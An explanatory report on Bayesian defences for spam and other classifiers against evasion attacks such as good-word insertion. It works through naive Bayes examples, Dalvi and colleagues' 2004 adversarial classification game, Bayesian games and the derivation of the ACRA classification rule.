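# Bayesian protection of classifiers during operation: inferring the original input behind a manipulated one

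## Classifiers, manipulated inputs and defence at operation time

A classifier is an algorithm that sorts inputs into categories, such as mail into spam and legitimate messages, or program files into malware and harmless software. Anyone who benefits when an input is put in the wrong category has a reason to tamper with it. Spammers misspell the words that filters react to, or pad their messages with words from ordinary correspondence, and malware authors disguise their code. Bayesian protection at operation time defends against such tampering. The defender, who runs the classifier and chooses the label, allows that an input may have been changed, treats the original as unknown, and uses probability to infer what it could have been. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) set out the method for spam, and statisticians based mostly at the Institute of Mathematical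 Sciences in Madrid have developed it since.

### A spam message with one word added

Classifiers work from features, which are measured properties of the input. Spam researchers often use a crude set of features, recording a 1 for each word in a fixed dictionary that the message contains and a 0 for each word it doesn't. Naveiro and colleagues use 54 words, so every message becomes a row of 54 zeros and ones, which doesn't record word order or repetition. Each message also has a true label, malicious (+) or innocent (−), which the defender has to guess.

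Suppose the dictionary has only three words: "free", "credit" and "meeting". A spammer (the attacker) writes a message that contains the first two, so its features are $x=(1,1,0)$, the original instance. Before sending it, the attacker adds "meeting", a word that is common in office mail and rare in spam. The defender receives $x'=(1,1,1)$, the observed instance, and never sees $x$. Researchers call this good-word insertion. It takes the attacker almost no effort, and the message is still spam.

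To label a message, the defender wants the probability that it is spam given its features. Bayes' rule gets this from quantities that are easier to estimate:

$$p(+\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid +)\,p(+)}{p(x\mid +)\,p(+)+p(x\mid -)\,p(-)}$$

Here $p(+)$ is the share of spam in all mail, and $p(x\mid +)$ is the share of spam messages that have exactly the features $x$. Estimating $p(x\mid +)$ directly is infeasible with 54 words, because there are $2^{54}$ possible patterns and only a few thousand messages to learn from. Naive Bayes therefore assumes that words occur independently within each class. This assumption is false ("free" and "credit" surely tend to occur together), but it means that only one probability per word per class has to be estimated, and $p(x\mid +)$ is then a product of these per-word probabilities.

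Suppose that 40% of mail is spam, which is close to the 1,813 out of 4,601 in the data set that Naveiro and colleagues use, and take these made-up word frequencies:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it |
|---|---|---|
| free | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| credit | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| meeting | 0.02 | 0.30 |

For the original message, $p(x\mid +)=0.5\times0.3\times0.98=0.147$ and $p(x\mid -)=0.1\times0.1\times0.7=0.007$. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6 gives a probability of spam of about 0.93. The one-word alteration makes both products 0.003, which lowers the probability of spam to 0.40 and divides the odds on spam by 21.

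The arithmetic is correct. Among messages that nobody has tampered with, 40% of those containing all three words would be spam. The mistake is to apply frequencies that describe original messages to a message that may have been manipulated. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) explains that a defender unaware of the attacker classifies on the features received instead of the actual ones.

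### From probabilities to labels

A probability of 0.93 or 0.40 is not yet a decision. Losing a real message to the spam folder is usually worse than seeing one more advertisement, and the defender can build that in by giving each outcome a utility $u(\hat y,y)$, the value of choosing label $\hat y$ when the truth is $y$. The defender then picks the label with the highest expected utility:

$$\hat y^{*}=\arg\max_{\hat y}\ \big[\,u(\hat y,+)\,p(+\mid x)+u(\hat y,-)\,p(-\mid x)\,\big]$$

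If every correct label is worth 1 and every error 0, the rule reduces to choosing the more probable class. In one of the settings where Naveiro and colleagues weight the errors unequally, a correct label is worth 1, letting spam through is worth −1 and blocking legitimate mail is worth −5. Write $p$ for the probability of spam. Blocking the message is then worth $p-5(1-p)=6p-5$ on average, and delivering it is worth $-p+(1-p)=1-2p$, so the defender should block only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. The value of $p$ is above this threshold for the original spam message and far below it for the altered one.

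By the same calculation, a defender who strongly wants to avoid losing real mail makes the attacker's task easier, because the attacker then only needs to push $p$ below 0.75 rather than 0.5.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Naive Bayes is a generative classifier. It models $p(x\mid y)$, the distribution of features within each class, together with the class shares $p(y)$, and computes $p(y\mid x)$ with Bayes' rule. It is called generative because such a model could be used to generate imitation messages. A discriminative classifier models $p(y\mid x)$ directly and does not model which messages are common. The simplest case, logistic regression, learns a weight for each word, adds up the weights of the words present, and converts the total into a probability. A neural network replaces the sum with layers of transformations.

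Most classifiers in use are discriminative, according to the taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Some of them, such as support vector machines, draw a boundary between classes without producing probabilities. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* (2020) recommends a calibration step that turns their outputs into estimates of $p(y\mid x)$, so that the Bayesian method can be applied to them too.

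The distinction matters to a defender who wants to reason about originals. If the defender sees "free, credit, meeting", the added word might be "meeting" or "credit". A generative model gives the probability of each possible original. In the toy numbers, spam containing just "free" and "credit" is 21 times as common as spam containing just "free" and "meeting" (0.147 against 0.007). Logistic regression doesn't provide these probabilities, so the defender has to get a model of $p(x)$ from somewhere else. For this reason, the first version of the defence worked only with generative classifiers, and later work by Gallego and colleagues was needed to extend it.

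### Kinds of attack

Machine learning has a training stage, in which the algorithm learns from labelled examples, and an operation stage, in which the trained classifier labels new inputs. Attackers can strike at either. In a poisoning attack they tamper with the training data, for instance by getting spam into the collection under the label "legitimate", so that the filter learns the wrong lesson. In an evasion attack they leave the filter alone and alter what they send to it. Good-word insertion is evasion, and evasion is all that the Bayesian defence addresses. (Naveiro and colleagues write "exploratory attacks" for the same thing.)

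Attackers also differ in their goals. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, distinguish integrity violations, which move particular predictions towards the attacker's target, from availability violations, which raise the error rate until the system is useless. Getting a spam advertisement past a filter is an integrity violation, while altering legitimate mail so that a company's filter discards it would be an availability violation.

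In the literature on this defence, an "integrity attack" is one in which the attacker alters only malicious instances, to make them pass as innocent. The rest of this report uses the term the same way. NIST uses it more broadly, for any interference that shifts predictions towards the attacker's objective, including poisoning.

### Measuring the damage

A classifier's accuracy is the share of all inputs that it labels correctly. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent inputs that it labels malicious, and its false negative rate is the share of malicious inputs that it labels innocent. An integrity attack does not change innocent inputs, so against a fixed classifier it can succeed only by raising the false negative rate.

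Rios Insua and colleagues trained naive Bayes on the 4,601-message collection of real mail, then let a simulated attacker add at most one good word to each spam message in the test set. They repeated this over 100 random splits of the data. Accuracy fell moderately, from 0.886 to 0.761, but the false negative rate, the share of spam that got through, rose from 0.19 to 0.50. The standard deviation of the rate under attack was 0.25, so the damage varied a lot from split to split.

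The false positive rate did not change, as it should. The paper's table lists it as 0.680, which must be a misprint for 0.068. About three fifths of the messages are legitimate, so a filter that blocked 68% of those could not be right 88.6% of the time.

### Defending in training or on arrival

A defender can do the extra work before the classifier goes into operation. In adversarial training, the best-known method of this kind, the defender attacks the training examples and fits the classifier to the attacked versions. The trained classifier then labels new inputs in the usual way, at its usual speed.

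The alternative is to train on clean data and add a processing step for each input as it arrives. Purification methods, for example, restore a suspect input to a plausible clean version and pass that to the classifier. The Bayesian defence also works on inputs as they arrive, but it averages over many possible originals, whereas purification usually settles on one. Because the model of the attacker is used only at this stage, a defender can revise their assumptions about spammers without retraining the classifier. However, every message requires extra computation, and *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* acknowledges that this could be too much where a large model has to answer quickly.

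The names for these two approaches are inconsistent. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) call defences built in during training "proactive" and defences that act on arriving inputs "reactive". Naveiro Flores's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático*, instead uses "proactive" for defences that aim to prevent an attack and "reactive" for those that mitigate its effects. It classes the spam defence as "proactive", so the same method has opposite labels in the two texts.

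### What the defence takes for granted

The defence rests on a few assumptions, and some are safer than others.

The defender assumes that the training data are clean, learning $p(x\mid +)$ from past spam and treating it as the distribution of original messages. This is reasonable for a fresh laboratory data set. It is less reasonable for a filter in service, because spammers have been padding their messages for years and some of the padded ones will have ended up in the training data. To that extent, the model describes a mixture of original and altered messages, and the defender corrects for tampering that the learned frequencies already partly reflect.

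The defender also knows which alterations are possible. If the attacker can add at most one dictionary word, then "free, credit, meeting" has exactly four possible originals: the message itself and the three messages formed by deleting one of its words. With a limit of two added words, there are seven. If the attacker makes a change outside the assumed set, such as deleting "free" as well as adding "meeting", the true original is not on the defender's list, and the defender cannot recover it by weighting the listed originals more carefully.

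Restricting attention to integrity attacks means that innocent instances arrive unaltered. This greatly simplifies the problem, because if a message is legitimate then $x=x'$ and there is no need to infer the original input. The assumption seems fair for spam, since people who write legitimate mail have no particular wish to fool the filter. It would fail against a saboteur who wanted legitimate mail blocked.

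Two further conditions are usually assumed with little discussion. Attacks are deterministic, so applying a given alteration to a given message always yields the same result. The alteration also leaves the true label unchanged, which clearly holds for a spam message with one word added. The attacker need not alter every message, since leaving the spam as it is counts as one of the options.

### Adversarial risk analysis

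Even with a list of four possible originals, the defender still needs to know how likely the attacker would be to turn each of them into the message that arrived. The Madrid group estimates this with adversarial risk analysis, which advises one side only, here the defender, and treats the opponent's choice as a random variable. To forecast that choice, the defender writes down the attacker's decision problem, puts probability distributions on the preferences and beliefs in it that the defender does not know, and solves it. The idea goes back to Kadane and Larkey (1982), who examined in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* what happens to game theory if players simply hold personal probabilities about each other, and to Howard Raiffa, whom Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009) credit with the asymmetric approach of advising one party on the basis of a description of the others. Rios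 Insua, Rios and Banks (2009) turned it into a general framework in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, with counterterrorism and corporate competition in mind. The framework does not assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's utilities and probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Banks, Gallego and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, call that assumption unrealistic in fields where adversaries conceal information. This seems right for spammers, although the first formal treatment of the spam problem, a game published by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, relied on the assumption. The approach drew criticism from the start. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, the game theorist John Harsanyi replied to Kadane and Larkey that giving up game theory's solution concepts throws away valuable information, namely that the players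 are rational and expect each other to be. The spam defence keeps part of that information by modelling the attacker as someone who maximises expected utility, but it does not assume that the defender knows the attacker's utilities or expectations.

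## A game between classifier and attacker: Dalvi and colleagues, 2004

Naive Bayes filters worked well against spam until spammers learned to disguise their messages. Engineers patched the filters by hand, and the spammers found new tricks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) wanted to automate the defender's response. Their paper, *Adversarial Classification*, models the problem as a game between classifier and attacker, and derives a classifier that is optimal against the attacker's best attack on an ordinary filter. (The Madrid group's 2018 paper on spam has the same main title.) The Bayesian defence keeps most of this structure but doesn't assume that the defender can work out exactly what the attacker will do.

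### What each side wants

The defender weighs the utilities of right and wrong labels and may also face a cost for measuring a feature. The spam experiments leave out this cost because checking an email for a word takes almost no effort. It would matter in counter-terrorism, where collecting one more fact about someone can take staff and equipment.

The attacker gains when a malicious instance passes as innocent, loses when the defender catches it, and gets nothing either way from innocent instances. Changing the original $x$ into $x'$ costs the attacker $W(x,x')$, which is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. These costs can include lost business as well as effort, since a spammer who rewrites an advertisement too heavily will no longer sell anything with it. If $C$ is the defender's classifier and $A$ is the attacker's rule for altering instances, the attacker wants to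 maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} p(x,y)\,\big[\,U_A(C(A(x)),y)-W(x,A(x))\,\big]$$

The defender maximises the corresponding average of their own utility. Innocent instances always arrive unaltered, so this is a model of integrity attacks only.

### The cheapest disguise

Suppose the defender runs ordinary naive Bayes and the attacker knows it. The filter flags a message when the odds on spam exceed a threshold set by the defender's utilities. Taking logarithms turns the product of word frequencies into a sum, so every word moves the log odds up or down by a fixed amount. Dalvi and colleagues define the gap as the distance the attacker has to cover:

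$$\text{gap}(x)=\log\frac{p(+\mid x)}{p(-\mid x)}-\log\frac{u(-,-)-u(+,-)}{u(+,+)-u(-,+)}$$

In the three-word example, the odds that "free, credit" is spam are 14 to 1. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold is 1 and the gap is $\ln 14\approx2.64$. Adding "meeting" divides the odds by 21, which lowers the log odds by 3.04, so this one word is enough to close the gap.

With a realistic dictionary, the attacker can make many possible changes, each with a cost and an effect on the log odds. The attacker needs the set with the lowest total cost whose effects add up to the gap. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact method. Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds to whole steps and build up the solution one feature at a time, recording the lowest-cost way to cover each possible distance. They call the result the minimum cost camouflage. The attacker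 uses it only if it costs less than the gain from getting past the filter, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

### The defender's reply

Tampering changes only one of the quantities in Bayes' rule. The share of spam stays the same and so do the word patterns of legitimate mail. What changes is how often spam arrives with the features $x'$:

$$p_A(x'\mid +)=\sum_{x}p(x\mid +)\,p_A(x'\mid x,+)$$

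The last factor is the attack probability, the chance that the attacker turns a malicious $x$ into $x'$. In the 2004 model the defender can repeat the attacker's calculation for any $x$, so this factor is 1 if the attacker would send $x'$ and 0 otherwise. The sum then reduces to the total frequency of the originals that the attacker would have turned into $x'$, including $x'$ itself if the attacker would have left it unchanged.

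Take the message "free, credit, meeting" again, and suppose the attacker can afford to add one word. The attacker would treat its four possible originals as follows:

| Possible original | Naive Bayes probability of spam | What the attacker would do | Attack probability | Share of spam with these words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, credit, meeting | 0.40 | leave it, since it already passes | 1 | 0.003 |
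| free, credit | 0.93 | add "meeting" | 1 | 0.147 |
| free, meeting | 0.15 | leave it | 0 | 0.007 |
| credit, meeting | 0.07 | leave it | 0 | 0.003 |

Only the first two count, so $p_A(x'\mid+)=0.150$ instead of 0.003. The probability of spam goes from 0.40 to 0.97, and the disguise has failed.

Listing all the originals is harder with a large dictionary, because any subset of the words might be padding. Dalvi and colleagues narrow the search by proving that if the cheapest disguise for some original changes several features and produces $x'$, then $x'$ is also the cheapest disguise for an instance that already has some of those changes. The defender can therefore start with originals that are one change away from $x'$, keep those whose cheapest disguise is $x'$, and combine only their changes. Summing over only the one-change originals gives a lower bound on the full sum, and this bound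 worked well enough for classification in the experiments.

### Why the authors stop after one round

Game theorists normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists in the special case where every alteration either has unit cost or is impossible. They leave the question open for other cases and give two reasons.

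One reason is that equilibria are hard to compute. A classifier assigns a label to every possible pattern of features. Three words, each present or absent, make 8 patterns and so 256 possible classifiers, while $n$ words make $2^{2^n}$. The best general algorithms for finding equilibria can take time exponential in the number of strategies, which is doubly exponential in the number of words. The other reason is that equilibrium strategies assume an opponent who plays optimally. Dalvi and colleagues consider this "highly unrealistic" for spam, and point out that standard game theory offers no guidance when the assumption fails.

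Dalvi and colleagues instead use a short sequence of moves. The defender first trains naive Bayes as though nobody tampers with mail. The attacker then finds the best attack on that filter, assuming the defender is unaware of any attacker. Finally, the defender finds the best classifier against that attack.

Stopping there has an odd consequence. Suppose that in the toy example "free, credit" now arrives without padding. Under the model, no spammer would send it, since adding "meeting" takes little effort and gets it through. The new classifier therefore takes its frequency among spam to be zero and labels it legitimate with certainty. The most blatant message in the example now gets through unaltered, whether the spammer has worked out the defender's reply or has never heard of good-word insertion.

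### Tests on two collections of mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two collections. Ling-Spam has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Email-Data has 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs, and 789 spam messages. They split each collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn, after training on the other nine.

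They tried three kinds of attack. In the first, the spammer adds words at a cost of 1 each. In the second, the price of an added word depends on its length, at 0.1 per character. In the third, the spammer can't add anything but can replace a word with a synonym from the WordNet database, also at a cost of 1. Getting a message through is worth 20, so the spammer can afford 20 words or 200 characters. On the defender's side a correct label is worth 1, missed spam costs 1, and blocking a legitimate message costs 10, 100 or 1,000. With a cost of 10, the results on Ling-Spam were as follows:

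| Attack | Classifier | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | naive Bayes | 94 | 2 |
| added words | naive Bayes | 481 | 2 |
| added words | attacker-aware | 93 | 0 |
| added words, priced by length | naive Bayes | 477 | 2 |
| added words, priced by length | attacker-aware | 94 | 0 |
| synonyms | naive Bayes | 408 | 2 |
| synonyms | attacker-aware | 164 | 1 |

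When the attacker added twenty words, naive Bayes missed every spam message. The attacker-aware classifier missed only about as many as naive Bayes does on unmanipulated mail. It helped less when the attacker substituted synonyms, but still caught about two thirds of the spam.

The average utility per message also follows from the counts. With a cost of 10, naive Bayes scores 0.93 on clean mail and 0.66 on padded mail, while the attacker-aware classifier scores 0.94 on padded mail. With a cost of 1,000, the three scores are 0.54, 0.32 and 0.89, so the attacker-aware classifier appears to do much better under attack than naive Bayes does without one. Almost all of that advantage comes from one legitimate message, which naive Bayes blocked and the attacker-aware classifier let through. Dalvi and colleagues explain that attacks can reduce false positives because spammers rarely send spam unaltered,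 so an unaltered message that looks like spam is probably not spam.

The same reasoning let "free, credit" through in the toy example, and the experiments never tested it where it could fail. The paper reports results for the attacker-aware classifier only on mail attacked by the spammer it was built to expect. Since the spammer could disguise every spam message in the added-words test, if spammers sent those messages unaltered, the exact rule would label as legitimate all the spam that naive Bayes caught.

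Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for more rounds on Ling-Spam, with the attacker adding words to messages. In each round the attacker trained a naive Bayes model on the defender's latest labels and attacked that model, and the defender responded. The attacker-aware classifier beat plain naive Bayes in every round, but the defender's utility alternated between two values instead of settling. When spammers padded their messages with a set of innocent words, those words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the spammers went back to using them.

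### Where common knowledge enters

The strong results depend on the ones and zeros in the attack probability column. To fill in that column, the defender has to know the attacker's costs for changing a message, the attacker's gain from a delivered message, and which classifier the attacker believes is in use. The attacker in turn has to know the defender's word frequencies and utilities. *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* finds that the model assumes common knowledge at three points: when the attacker optimises against the filter, when the defender assumes that the attacker carries out exactly that attack, and when the defender uses this to compute $p_A(x'\mid+)$.

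The model assumes less than common knowledge. Each side knows the other's parameters, but the attacker wrongly believes that the defender is unaware of the attack. From the perspective of the Bayesian defence, the problem with the model is that the defender is certain how the attacker will act. Naveiro and colleagues describe the 2004 rule as the special case of their own in which every attack probability is 0 or 1.

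A little doubt about what the spammer will do makes a large difference. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 10% chance that a spammer leaves "free, credit" unaltered, and a 90% chance that the spammer adds "meeting". The padded message still has a 0.97 probability of being spam, while the probability for the unpadded one rises from 0 to 0.58. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the defender now catches both messages. The defender also does almost as well as before against the attacker that Dalvi and colleagues assumed.

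Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that the players are unlikely to know all of each other's parameters in practice, but think that each side could make a rough guess at the other's "and, indeed, its own". They leave imprecise knowledge and attackers who play suboptimally to future work. It is reasonable to assume that the players can make rough guesses, but the algorithm treats those guesses as exact, and the toy example shows how badly that can turn out.

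Daniel Lowd, whom Dalvi and colleagues thank for comments on a draft, soon afterwards wrote with Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research that it was unrealistic to assume the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. *Adversarial Learning*, their paper, studies an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the classifier by sending queries. This is an improvement, but it doesn't address what the defender knows about the attacker.

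### Attackers who see the classifier first

Later game theorists changed the order of moves. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. Brückner and Scheffer modelled spam filtering this way in 2011. The email provider deploys a filter, and spammers write new messages in response to it. The provider therefore looks for the filter that will perform best after spammers respond, which means solving one optimisation problem inside another.

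This corrects one weakness of the 2004 model, because the attacker now responds to the current filter instead of an old one. It also requires less shared knowledge, since, as Rios Insua and colleagues point out, an attacker who can see the filter doesn't have to know anything about the defender's preferences. But the defender still has to know the attacker's costs exactly to solve the inner problem.

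Benfield and colleagues (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, propose a version of these games for regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Their model is "pessimistic", meaning that if several responses are equally good for the attacker, the defender prepares for the most harmful one. This removes the need to assume that the attacker has a single best response, but it does not address uncertainty about the attacker's goals.

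### Games with a prior over attackers

Harsanyi's work in the 1960s gave game theory a standard way to represent such ignorance. In a Bayesian game, each player has a type that determines their payoffs, and the other players know only a probability distribution over that type. A Bayesian equilibrium assigns a strategy to each type of each player so that no player, whatever their type, could expect to do better by changing only their own strategy.

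Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) applied this to machine learning in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*. Their learner has a prior over the attacker's objective, and they work out conditions under which exactly one Bayesian equilibrium exists. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021) describe the set-up in more detail in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*. The attacker has private weights for how much each data point matters. The learner chooses one set of model parameters to minimise the expected loss over all the weights the attacker might have, while the attacker's strategy specifies how to manipulate the data for each possible set of weights.

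The 2013 uniqueness conditions covered only quadratic costs and so excluded the logistic loss, which suits problems like spam filtering. Guo and colleagues extend the conditions to a wider class of smooth convex costs and give algorithms that provably converge. They also warn that computing Bayesian equilibria is hard in general, so tractable cases like these depend on special structure.

Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study classification itself and let the defender use any classifier. The defender has a prior over $m$ types of attacker. Apart from a penalty for false alarms, which only the defender bears, one side's gain is the other's loss. The game has equilibria only in mixed strategies, meaning that both sides randomise. One possible explanation for the endless cycle in the 2004 experiment is therefore that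 both sides played deterministically, and every fixed choice has a counter, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The defender's equilibrium strategy turns out to be simple. The defender picks a ceiling $G_i$ on what each type $i$ can expect to gain, and flags an instance $v$ with probability

$$\pi(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i\frac{U_i^u(v)-G_i}{U_i^u(v)+U_i^d(v)}\Big\}$$

where $U_i^u(v)$ is the attacker's gain if $v$ gets through and $U_i^d(v)$ is the loss if the defender detects it. This is the lowest rate of flagging that holds every type to its ceiling. A problem with a huge number of possible classifiers therefore comes down to choosing $m$ numbers.

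Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate this with 284,807 European card transactions, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They assume that a fraudster gains the amount of the transaction if it goes through and nothing otherwise. With a ceiling of €70, the formula flags a €700 transaction 90% of the time, so a fraudster who tries it makes €70 on average. The chance of flagging a €700 transaction fell from about 0.9 when false alarms cost little to about 0.1 when they cost a lot. The example has only one type of attacker, so it doesn't test how the method handles uncertainty about the attacker's aims.

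The model also has no original instance, because its attackers choose $v$ freely instead of altering a message they want to deliver. A defender who uses it therefore doesn't consider what a suspicious message looked like before it was altered, whereas Dalvi and colleagues sum over the possible originals.

### Do Bayesian games already solve the problem?

A game theorist could object that the case for adversarial risk analysis argues against an outdated form of game theory. If the complaint is that nobody knows the attacker's utilities, Bayesian games addressed that long ago, and Großhans and colleagues brought them into machine learning five years before the Madrid group's first spam paper. Naveiro and colleagues acknowledge that work and call it the only attempt in this area to relax the common knowledge assumption.

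Rios Insua and colleagues reply that a Bayesian game still assumes common knowledge. The players no longer know each other's types, but in Harsanyi's formulation they share one prior over the types, and that prior is common knowledge. Suppose a company believes that 70% of spammers are careless and 30% are careful, and tunes its filter accordingly. A spammer who can't see the filter has to predict it. The equilibrium describes what happens only if the spammer bases that prediction on the same percentages, and it is hard to see how the spammer would learn them.

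This reply succeeds against the regression game, where the two sides move simultaneously and the attacker's best manipulation depends on parameters that the learner derived from a private opinion about attackers. It is less decisive against Bayesian games in general. Guo and colleagues note that Mertens and Zamir relaxed Harsanyi's framework in 1985 to allow for players' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Game theory can therefore do without a shared prior in principle, but somebody would have to write down the beliefs at each level, and the owner of a spam filter cannot find out most of them.

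The reply is weaker still against Roussillon and Loiseau. They assume that both players know everything except the attacker's type, but their defender's strategy maximises the worst result that any attacker behaviour could produce, given the mix of types, so the guarantee holds whatever the attacker believes. The defender doesn't need to know the mix in advance either, since their training method works from a labelled sample. However, their approach assumes that the attacker's gain is equal or proportional to the defender's loss. This is plausible for card fraud, where the bank has to refund the customer, but much less so for spam. As Guo and colleagues point out, a fraudster who profits from spam does not have exactly opposite aims to an email provider, and a defender who plans for the worst case can end up too pessimistic. The defender also still has to specify each type's payoffs.

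When the attacker can see the filter, the defender in Rios Insua and colleagues' version of adversarial risk analysis chooses the filter with the best average result over the attacker's possible responses. A game theorist who gave the defender a prior over possible attackers would compute the same thing. The two sides don't need a shared prior, because the attacker sees the filter and has nothing to guess.

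The two approaches differ when the attacker has to guess. Equilibrium then requires the two sides' expectations to be consistent with each other. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender instead models the attacker's beliefs about the defender, which depend on what the attacker thinks the defender believes about the attacker, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at the level where the defender has no information left, and put a non-informative distribution there. They connect this reasoning with level-k thinking, an idea from behavioural economics in which players reason only a few steps ahead. The 2004 model has the same structure, with a naive defender, an attacker who exploits the naivety, and a defender who anticipates the attacker, but it has no uncertainty at any step.

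Choosing where to stop is a judgement that a critic can fairly call arbitrary. This seems the smaller problem for spam, because a defender can vary the assumed beliefs and see whether the labels change, as Naveiro and colleagues later did in a comparison with a game-theoretic classifier. But a one-sided forecast has no guarantee against an attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it, whereas Roussillon and Loiseau's strategy has one if their assumptions about payoffs hold.

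## Classifying by summing over possible originals

The defender in the 2004 game sums over the original messages that could have produced the one it received, and is certain what the attacker would do with each original. Naveiro and colleagues keep the sum but assign probabilities to what the attacker might do. They call the resulting classifier ACRA, for adversarial classification based on adversarial risk analysis.

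### Deriving the ACRA rule

Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes $X$ for the original input and $X'$ for the input that arrives. An ordinary filter estimates $p(y\mid X=x')$ from clean training data alone. The defender needs $p(y\mid X'=x')$, the probability of each label among messages that arrive with the features $x'$, which also depends on what attackers do.

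The defender wants the label with the highest expected utility, given what arrived:

$$\hat y^{*}(x')=\arg\max_{\hat y}\sum_{y\in\{+,-\}}u(\hat y,y)\,p(y\mid X'=x')$$

Bayes' rule turns the last factor into $p(y)\,p_A(x'\mid y)$ divided by the overall probability of receiving $x'$. As in the 2004 model, $p_A(x'\mid y)$ is the share of class $y$ that arrives with features $x'$ once the attacker has been at work. The divisor is the same whichever label the defender is considering, so the defender can drop it:

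$$\hat y^{*}(x')=\arg\max_{\hat y}\sum_{y\in\{+,-\}}u(\hat y,y)\,p(y)\,p_A(x'\mid y)$$

A message arrives as $x'$ if it started as some original $x$ and the attacker chose an alteration $a$ that turned $x$ into $x'$. Adding up all such routes gives

$$p_A(x'\mid y)=\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}\ \sum_{a\in\mathcal A(x)}p(x'\mid x,a)\,p(a\mid x,y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Here $\mathcal A(x)$ is the set of alterations the attacker can make to $x$, including leaving it unchanged, and $\mathcal X'$ is the set of possible originals. From right to left, the factors are how often class $y$ produces $x$, how likely the attacker is to choose $a$, and whether $a$ turns $x$ into $x'$. The last factor, $p(x'\mid x,a)$, doesn't depend on the label, because adding "meeting" to a message has the same result whether or not the message is spam.

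Two of the assumptions from the first section now simplify the expression. Attacks are deterministic, so $p(x'\mid x,a)$ is either 1 or 0, and the inner sum keeps only the alterations that lead from $x$ to $x'$. Their total probability is the attack probability, $p_A(x'\mid x,y)$. The attacker also never touches innocent messages. For legitimate mail, the only original that could have produced $x'$ is therefore $x'$ itself, and the double sum shrinks to $p(x'\mid -)$, which the defender has already learned from clean data. What remains is the ACRA rule:

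$$\hat y^{*}(x')=\arg\max_{\hat y}\Big[u(\hat y,+)\,p(+)\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,+)\,p(x\mid +)\;+\;u(\hat y,-)\,p(-)\,p(x'\mid -)\Big]$$

Most of these quantities are routine to obtain. Training a generative classifier gives the class shares and word frequencies, and the defender sets the utilities by judging how harmful each kind of error is. Only the attack probabilities require the defender to think about an opponent, and ACRA gets them by simulating the attacker's decision problem.

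### Which originals are possible

An original $x$ belongs to $\mathcal X'$ if at least one available alteration turns it into $x'$.

If the attacker can add at most one word, the defender's list of possible originals is usually shorter than the attacker's list of options. With a dictionary of 54 words, a spammer whose message contains ten of them has 45 options: adding any one of the other 44 or adding nothing. A defender who receives a message with ten dictionary words has only 11 possible originals. But for each original, the defender has to compare all the options the attacker would have had to work out the attack probability.

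If the defender is less sure which alterations are possible, Gallego Alcalá suggests treating every instance within some distance of $x'$ as a candidate original. For 54 binary features and a distance of one change, this gives 55 candidates regardless of how many words the message contains, because the attacker may have deleted words as well as added them. Including too many candidates takes more computing time but doesn't distort the result, as long as the defender gives the impossible originals an attack probability of zero.

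### The rule as a threshold

With two labels, the defender only has to check whether blocking the message has a higher expected utility than delivering it. Naveiro and colleagues rearrange the rule so that the defender blocks exactly when

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,+)\,p(x\mid +)\;>\;t,\qquad t=\frac{[u(-,-)-u(+,-)]\;p(-)\,p(x'\mid -)}{[u(+,+)-u(-,+)]\;p(+)}$$

The threshold $t$ depends on how serious each kind of error is, the share of spam in the mail and how often legitimate messages look like $x'$. It doesn't depend on the attacker, and a naive Bayes filter uses the same $t$. The two classifiers differ only on the left-hand side, where naive Bayes uses $p(x'\mid +)$, the frequency of $x'$ among unaltered spam.

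The sum can be larger or smaller than that frequency. Separating $x'$ from the other originals gives

$$\sum_{x\in\mathcal X'}p_A(x'\mid x,+)\,p(x\mid +)=p(x'\mid +)+\sum_{x\neq x'}p_A(x'\mid x,+)\,p(x\mid +)-\big[1-p_A(x'\mid x',+)\big]\,p(x'\mid +)$$

The second term on the right is the spam that attackers turn into $x'$, and the third is the spam that they change from $x'$ into something else. Attackers don't create or destroy spam in this model, so if their manipulation makes one pattern more suspicious, it makes others less suspicious.

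The threshold form also lets the defender classify some messages without a model of the attacker. Attack probabilities can't exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed the combined frequency of all the possible originals among spam. If that total is below $t$, the defender can deliver the message whatever spammers do.

### Certainty as a special case

If every attack probability is 0 or 1, the ACRA sum becomes the total frequency of the originals that the attacker turns into $x'$, which is the rule Dalvi and colleagues derived in 2004.

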